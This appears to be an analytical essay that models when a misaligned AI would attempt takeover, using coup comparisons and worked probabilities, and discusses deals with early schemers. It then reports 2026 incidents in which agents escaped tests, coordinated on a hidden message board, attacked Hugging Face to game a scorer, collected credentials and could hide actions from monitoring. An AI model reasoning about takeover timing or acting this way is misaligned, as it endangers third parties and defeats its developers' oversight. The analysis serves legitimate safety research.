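In a later essay, Carlsmith illustrates the framework with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would then have to live on the run. Suppose her job is worth 50 to her, the money 90 and failure −50, and her dislike of lying and stealing takes 20 off the value of the money. She would need an 83% chance of success for stealing to be worthwhile, so she doesn't steal. Without scruples she would need 71%, which is still more than she has. But if she knew the company was about to fire her, staying honest would be worth 0 to her. She would then need only 42% and would steal despite her scruples.

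Carlsmith's main point is that the classic argument assumes an AI so capable that it could take over easily and in many different ways. Such an AI would not have to worry about failure and could probably find a route that avoided anything it was unwilling to do, so even a slight preference for having power would be enough for it to try. If an AI's chance of success is well below 100%, all five factors matter and it is much less clear whether it would try. Failed attempts would mostly come from these weaker AIs, so predicting whether an AI would try again requires weighing all five factors.

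How an AI takes power also affects what it gains. If the takeover wrecked the power grid and the chip factories, the AI would control much less than it had hoped to. Similarly, a general may not want to govern a capital he has had to shell.

Carlsmith's critics disagree about how good the peaceful option would be. Some expect it to be worth almost nothing to an AI whose goals don't overlap with people's. Others think an AI could get much of what it wants by working, trading and bargaining, as most people do even though their goals differ from their neighbours'. The second view would be more convincing if AIs could keep what they earned, but the law doesn't yet let them own anything.

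### Reasons not to wait

An AI whose abilities are growing has a reason to wait, but waiting helps only if its chance of success grows fast enough to outweigh the risk of losing the opportunity. Suppose that each month its chance of success rises by a fifth, say from 10% to 12%, and there is a 10% risk that its developer retrains or drops it. Waiting a month multiplies its overall chance of success by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so it should wait. If the monthly risk is 20%, the factor is 0.96, and it should act now. The officers in Sudduth's model make the same kind of comparison when they decide whether to rebel before a purge takes effect.

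An AI that waits could lose its opportunity. Further training might accidentally change its goals, or its developer might notice a problem and try to correct them. The developer might also abandon the model because a competitor has a better one or a new chief executive has other plans. If these risks are high, the first takeover attempts could come from AIs much weaker than those in most stories about AI takeover, and perhaps incompetent in some respects.

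Other AIs could create the same urgency. Suppose misaligned AIs have incompatible goals, so one that defeats humanity must still defeat the others. Suppose also that an AI has a 1% chance of beating humanity today, and that this chance doubles every year. It is the only such AI now, but the number of equally strong contenders grows by 50% a year. After six years it has a 64% chance against humanity and is one of about 11 contenders, so waiting has raised its overall chance from 1% to 5.6%.

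If the two growth rates are swapped, the AI's overall chance of success falls from 1% to 0.75% in the first year and keeps falling. Its best choice is then to attack immediately, even though it will almost certainly lose. AIs that improve slowly would therefore have the strongest reason to attack early, and people might see a long series of attempts with little chance of success.

That conclusion depends on the AIs treating one another as enemies. They might instead agree to divide whatever they won in proportion to their strength. The objection is that nobody could enforce such an agreement, so each AI would be tempted to betray the others first. The factions that fought President Aquino cooperated in 1989 without anyone to enforce their alliance, but they lost, so they never reached the harder stage of sharing power. Rival AIs might also help people stop whichever AI was closest to winning,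 which would lower every AI's chances.

People also disagree about whether an AI would make these comparisons well. Some argue that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently taking power would be capable enough to choose its moment rationally. Others reply that training rewards an AI for understanding the world and doing its tasks, but gives it little practice in deciding how much to risk for its future goals. Coups don't settle this, but if AIs vary as much as officers do, some will attack too early and others will wait too long.

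### How the cost of failure changes the choice

Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of taking power now and would have a 40% chance in a year. There is only a 20% chance that it will still be in use with its goals unchanged by then, so waiting is worth

0.2 × 40% = 8%.

If a failed attempt would end its prospects completely, acting now is worth 5%, so it waits. But if a failed attempt would leave it with half of its later chance, acting now is worth

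5% + (95% × 4%) = 8.8%,

so it acts. Its abilities are the same in both cases, and only the cost of failing has changed.

| Share of its later chance that survives a failure | Value of acting now | Lowest chance at which it would act now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| A quarter | 6.9% | 6.1% |
| Half | 8.8% | 4.2% |
| Three quarters | 10.7% | 2.1% |
| All | 12.6% | Above zero |

The less an AI stands to lose by failing, the earlier and weaker its attempts will be. Whether anything of a model would survive a failed attempt depends mostly on its developer, as the previous section explained.

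An AI also has more reason to retry when it has little to lose by failing again. After the first failure in the third row, the AI has only a 4% chance of success if it waits, because the failure halved its later chance. If a second failure would halve that again, the AI should retry immediately if the attempt has more than about a 2% chance of success. An officer who expects to be arrested after a failed coup is in a similar position. The developer's response to the first failure could still stop the AI from retrying by reducing the chance that an immediate attempt succeeds to below 2%.

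Making an AI expect to lose everything if it fails has a drawback for people. The AI stays hidden until its chance of success is 40%, and the total risk of a takeover is 8%. An AI that expects to keep half of its later chance after a failure tries early. This raises the total risk to 8.8%, but there is a 95% chance that people see the early attempt fail. If they then respond better than the AI expected and leave it only a tenth of its later chance, the total risk is 5.8%. People would be safer than if the AI had waited, provided the failed attempt did little damage.

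The model gives the AI no peaceful option worth having, ignores later AIs that might share its goals, and assumes that those goals either survive intact or disappear. Training might instead change them only slightly, which the AI might accept in return for a much better chance of success. Allowing for these things would mostly make waiting more attractive. The model also leaves out rival AIs and overconfidence, which would make waiting less attractive. An AI that believed its 5% chance of success was 10% would act now even if failure meant losing everything.

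### Paying an AI to cooperate

Several researchers have proposed co-opting AIs, much as rulers co-opt possible plotters. Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris (2025) argue for this in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*. A schemer is an AI that pretends to cooperate while secretly working against its developer. An early schemer is too weak to have a realistic chance of gaining lasting power (they put its chance at 1% or less), and it can expect a more capable model to replace it soon.

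They propose offering such an AI a donation to a foundation that would further its interests, as long as it did nothing harmful with the money. In return, the AI would reveal that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and help make later models safe. Its alternatives are poor. It could help a later AI take power and hope for a reward, but it can't negotiate with an AI that doesn't exist yet. Stastny and colleagues compare this to betraying a besieged city and hoping the conquerors will be grateful.

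How much people would have to offer the AI depends on what they want it to do. In the worked example where half the later chance survives, acting now gives the AI a chance of winning only 0.8 percentage points higher than waiting does. An offer worth slightly more to it than 0.8% of the value of winning would persuade it to wait. But this would delay it by only a year, after which it may have a 40% chance and want much more. A confession would probably end its prospects, so the offer would have to be worth more than 8.8% of the value of winning. In the online discussion of *Making deals with early schemers*, one commenter suggested paying something for a confession and more for convincing evidence, since sceptics might not believe a confession alone.

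If winning means controlling the world, even a 1% chance of it is worth an enormous sum to an AI that values every extra dollar equally. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper published by Forethought, therefore recommends training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before. In its main example, an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of rebelling successfully and a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it. If it valued every extra dollar equally, people would have to offer it most of the universe. But a risk-averse AI in the same position values $394 at about 98% of the most that any amount of money could be worth to it, so an offer of about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day if spread over time, is enough.

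An AI can also be too cautious. If it valued small sums too highly, it might steal $10 when almost certain to get away with it, and give up a larger but less certain wage. But the range to aim for is wide. An AI with a risk aversion 10,000 times weaker would accept about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be affordable if its work were valuable enough.

A developer who fails to give an AI the right goals may also fail to give it the right attitude to risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* answers this objection by arguing that risk aversion is a broad target and easy to reward accurately. It also suggests that risk aversion partly explains why people rarely try to take over the world. That is plausible, but the people who attempt coups are presumably among the least cautious, and one incautious model could be enough for an attempt.

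*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a later response to the Redwood proposal, raises the possibility that developers will have very little time to make deals. If AI progresses quickly, they might go almost directly from models they can control without offering anything in return to models that won't accept anything they can offer. It is also difficult to bargain with an AI that is very easy to satisfy. Withholding what it wants may be wrong, but if people give it that unconditionally, they have nothing left to bargain with.

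### Making the promises believable

Plotters had reason to distrust concessions from a ruler like Mobutu, and an AI has even more reason to distrust an offer from its developer. Once the AI confesses, the developer has most of what it wanted and could retrain the AI without keeping its promise. The developer also controls much of what the AI sees, so the AI may suspect that the offer is only a test.

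A bigger offer can't make up for too little trust if the AI is easily satisfied. Suppose the risk-averse AI had a 50% chance of winning but thought there was only a 40% chance that people would pay. No sum would be enough, because it would prefer a 50% chance of winning to a 40% chance of even unlimited wealth. An AI that valued each additional unit of resources equally would accept a large enough offer, but at those odds it would want more than the whole universe. Deals are therefore most promising with weak AIs. If the risk-averse AI had a 1% chance of winning, a 40% chance of payment would be ample.

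People also have to worry about whether the AI will keep its promises. They can immediately check some kinds of evidence that it is misaligned, but not a promise never to seize power. Redwood Research suggests holding back most of the money until people can better check whether the AI kept its word, which would also give the AI a reason to want people to remain in control. *A taxonomy of barriers* favours quick, irreversible payments in exchange for things people can check at once. The right timing depends on what the AI is selling, because paying later protects people from being cheated, while paying immediately protects the AI.

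It may also be unclear who is making the promise, since one copy of a model may not care whether another gets paid. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends paying every copy, which would be affordable at 10 cents a day. A ruler faces a harder version of this problem when he buys off a faction's leader and has to hope the other officers follow.

Legal rights could make payment more credible. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that giving AIs rights such as property ownership would reduce their incentive to use violence. An AI that could own property would have something to lose, and it would not have to confess to anything to get that right. Granting such rights resembles a ruler sharing influence with insiders through a legislature.

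But a right protects an AI only if people are willing to defend it. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that people might not object if a government confiscated an AI's property, because they wouldn't expect their own to be taken next. Wealth could also make a later takeover attempt more likely to succeed, much as rewarding a general of doubtful loyalty with a larger command could help him stage a coup.

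An AI company may lack the authority to make the most valuable promises. It can't commit a future government to respecting an AI's property. One reader of the taxonomy also expected governments to strongly disapprove of companies that negotiated privately with AIs they knew to be misaligned. President Ramos could offer rebel officers an amnesty because he led the government that would otherwise have prosecuted them. A company acting alone would have to offer something it controls, such as money the AI can spend immediately or time on the company's own computers.

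## How developers responded when AI agents broke out of tests in 2026

In 2026, AI agents at several companies broke out of tests and training runs and accessed computer systems without permission. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs or browsing the web. Nobody has shown that any of these incidents was a bid for power, but they bear on the narrower question of what the people in charge do after a failure and whether it happens again.

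### What the agents were trying to do

The largest known incident is the attack on Hugging Face in July. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, and a scientist from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another shared a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had a hacking task they could not solve in the permitted way, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade them, so that they could fool it.

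Hugging Face's investigators thought the attacker was after test materials and reference solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The METR and Redwood account of the motive is more convincing, because its investigators could read what the agents wrote while deciding what to do. But there was far too much to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They admit they can't rule out that it misled them. A ruler who asked one of the rebel officers to summarise the evidence about a coup would be in a similar position.

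According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), nothing the agents found in the attack could have improved their scores, because the scorer didn't run the check they were trying to get around.

People who fear an AI takeover will worry more about another of OpenAI's findings, that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. An AI seeking power would do the same. These agents were apparently trying to get a better test score, and some others refused to take part in the attack on ethical grounds. But the investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so the lack of evidence for a bid for power partly reflects the limits of the investigation.

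### OpenAI's two pauses

Agents in training left the first message for one another on 12 May and reached the internet on 26 May, well before the events of July. A team at OpenAI noticed both that month, but the leaders who later handled the security response didn't know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

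OpenAI's security team opened an investigation on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service. The team blocked a route it knew about and later rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new board. They broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part two days later (OpenAI, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. By then the attack had largely died down. Activity had dropped on 12 July, a week before OpenAI's alarm, and Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop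 to many agents reaching the end of their runs and to the group finding little of use.

OpenAI then quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. It also paused some research uses of its most advanced models, including runs that could execute code, which it said caused great cost and delay. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* added that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

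On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error during training and reached the internet again. California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. Less than a month earlier, in August, OpenAI had said it expected staff who received its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If the allegation is true and this alert was in that class, OpenAI missed its own deadline by an hour and a half.

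OpenAI went further in its second response, pausing training of its most capable models and having teams of agents try to break out of its systems, which exposed flaws it hadn't known about. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, but the company didn't announce this until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Models now practise on stored copies of web pages.

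In September, one of OpenAI's security engineers had complained online about people who kept telling the company to just disconnect its models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) recounts his explanation that training needed access to many different resources and tools. Within weeks the company had adopted a version of what those people wanted, evidently because a second failure had made the obstacles worth overcoming.

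OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back, and described a safety review that models must pass before each new stage of use.

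### Anthropic's late discovery

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found its incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed one. It began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. The earliest breach, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught it.

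On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment gave the models internet access. Anthropic had deliberately switched off their safeguards against hacking for the tests. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that its next step would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then persuaded itself that they were simulated.

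Mistaking a real system for a simulation is quite different from deciding to attack someone, though the damage could be the same. The mistake also complicates using tests to find misaligned models. A developer wants a model to behave well even when it thinks nothing is real, but a model that has learned to expect simulations may treat a real system as another one.

Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 31 August it announced a partial resumption with new rules for outside testers. It also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and planned an independent review by METR, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the company had found a fourth case by 10 September.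 This doesn't show that the August measures had failed, because the incident may have happened before they were introduced.

In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic conceded that it had no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release checks. It has since added a test that puts models in a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. This is a sensible way to catch the same failure again, but Anthropic doubts that it can reliably find the most worrying behaviour in advance.

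### How many incidents, and how often

Counts of the incidents vary far more than counts of coups. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR counted 44 cases across the major developers, including cases where agents faked results. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) describes an even larger number of events that companies and researchers were still examining in September.

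California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By the state's count, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 of these incidents. Losing control of an agent doesn't necessarily mean that it attacked anyone. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

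These numbers can't be converted into rates because nobody has published how many test runs they came from. The only usable rate comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. These actions occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under the same conditions is probably between 5% and 14%.

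Those conditions were unusual because, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5 was running without its safeguards against hacking and the testers had deliberately given it internet access. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) also reported unauthorised actions by agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8% therefore describes models given hacking tasks with some of their restraints removed, and it would badly overstate the risk from a model that answers customers' questions.

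OpenAI repeated the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face attack, this time using the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models. It found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 with these restraints. A hundredfold drop would bring the institute's rate to 0.08%, or about 800 in every million runs. The two tests differ, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that even good safeguards could leave many incidents when companies run agents on a very large scale.

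### Why it happened again

OpenAI's agents broke out of tests in May, were out again by 8 July after a repair, and escaped again on 20 September. As with coups, the escapes could have recurred because the underlying conditions persisted or because one escape made the next more likely.

Lasting conditions probably explain most of the July recurrence. The repair had erased the old message board, so the new agents couldn't have read its advice, but they were working on the same sort of impossible task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the new board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

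Training may also have made successful cheating lead to more cheating, even if the agents sent each other no messages. During a run that helped produce the main model behind the attack, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and the training rewarded some of this behavior. This resembles the theory that successful coups encourage more coups, except that here the developer unintentionally provided the encouragement.

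Developers can change both causes. OpenAI says it is now training models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. Anthropic is removing training tasks that reward bad behaviour. But fixing known causes may not be enough if models keep becoming more persistent. In a post on models that work for long periods, OpenAI described one that often kept looking for a way around a barrier where earlier models would have given up and returned to the user.

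It is too early to know whether the October measures worked. Several months without another reported escape from OpenAI's training would not prove that they did, because an escape can go unnoticed for a long time, as Anthropic's April breach did.

### How the responses compare with those of rulers

A ruler normally learns of a coup attempt within hours, because an attempt is by definition overt. The agents' activity was more like a coup plot, because someone had to discover it.

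| Incident | Activity began | Response began | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents first reach the internet | 26 May | 5 July | 40 days |
| They regain access and attack Hugging Face | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days |
| Anthropic's earliest known breach | April | 23 July | About 3 months |
| OpenAI's model reaches the internet in training | 20 September | 20 September | Minutes to detect, 2 hours to stop (alleged) |

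OpenAI clearly got faster. It could apparently have done so sooner, since the company says the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It already had similar monitoring in July but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI took more than twice as long to notice that anything was wrong as President Stevens of Sierra Leone took to get foreign troops into his country after a coup attempt, which was five days.

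OpenAI punished selectively, as many rulers do. It quarantined the model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, but kept GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the rest, in public use with its normal safeguards. Keeping Sol in use was reasonable if those safeguards work as well as OpenAI's test suggests. The earlier comparison with Tejero is unfair in one respect, because he got his old position back with nobody watching him, whereas OpenAI added monitoring. But the model that escaped in September was presumably not the quarantined one, so quarantining the model behind most of the attack did not remove the danger.

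OpenAI gave outsiders some access, but on its own terms. The investigators from METR and Redwood took no payment and received over a thousand transcripts. But they couldn't question the main model, and OpenAI decided which events were in scope and could remove confidential information from their report. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the planned repairs would work. In a separate pilot review, published in October, METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities at OpenAI, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards on its released products, but the reviewers had not verified this.

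This is still more scrutiny than most rulers accept after a coup. Hugging Face, a state government and members of Congress also had reasons to challenge the developers' accounts.

Rival developers did better than the four in the earlier example, who learned nothing from a fifth's experience. In July, Anthropic started its search within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. In October, it began restricting its newest models' internet access about two weeks before OpenAI announced the same policy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would be worth the burden for a company acting alone. Neither company ended up acting alone, though their restrictions were less drastic than he had in mind.

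Their failures were also connected. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at three developers involved one outside testing company. A shared supplier can spread the same mistake to several developers, but correcting it at the supplier protects all of them.

Copying a rival's security measures is much easier than agreeing to slow down together. Anthropic says it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing AI development, but OpenAI decided on its own to pause in August and September, which did not oblige anyone else to stop. The major companies signed an agreement on responsible development organised by the White House, but it isn't binding. The White House also issued a directive telling AI companies to secure their systems after Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on some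 US government websites, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A failed coup leaves the ruler in office, so his defences worked in the end, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face got in, and the failure was OpenAI's. Developers can learn more about the weakness of their defences from the agents' success than from a failed takeover attempt. They can learn less from it about how a defender behaves after winning, which is what most research on failed coups measures.

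Developers also deliberately create the conditions for these incidents by switching off a model's safeguards and giving it hacking tasks to find out how dangerous it could be. OpenAI now has its strongest models repeatedly try to escape, and it regards the flaws they find as a benefit. No sensible ruler would have his officers rehearse a coup every week, but a developer can run such exercises in isolation and discard the copies of the model afterwards. That isolation can fail, as it did in July.

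The biggest difference may be who gets hurt. A ruler who responds badly to a coup may be killed in the next one, but when OpenAI's agents broke out, the main outside victim was another company. One of the METR investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last, but an attack can be a warning to the world without being a threat to the developer. Courts can make the developer pay some of the cost. California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, roughly the value of the computing credits that the METR and Redwood investigators used in six days. A court could count violations differently, and an order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more.
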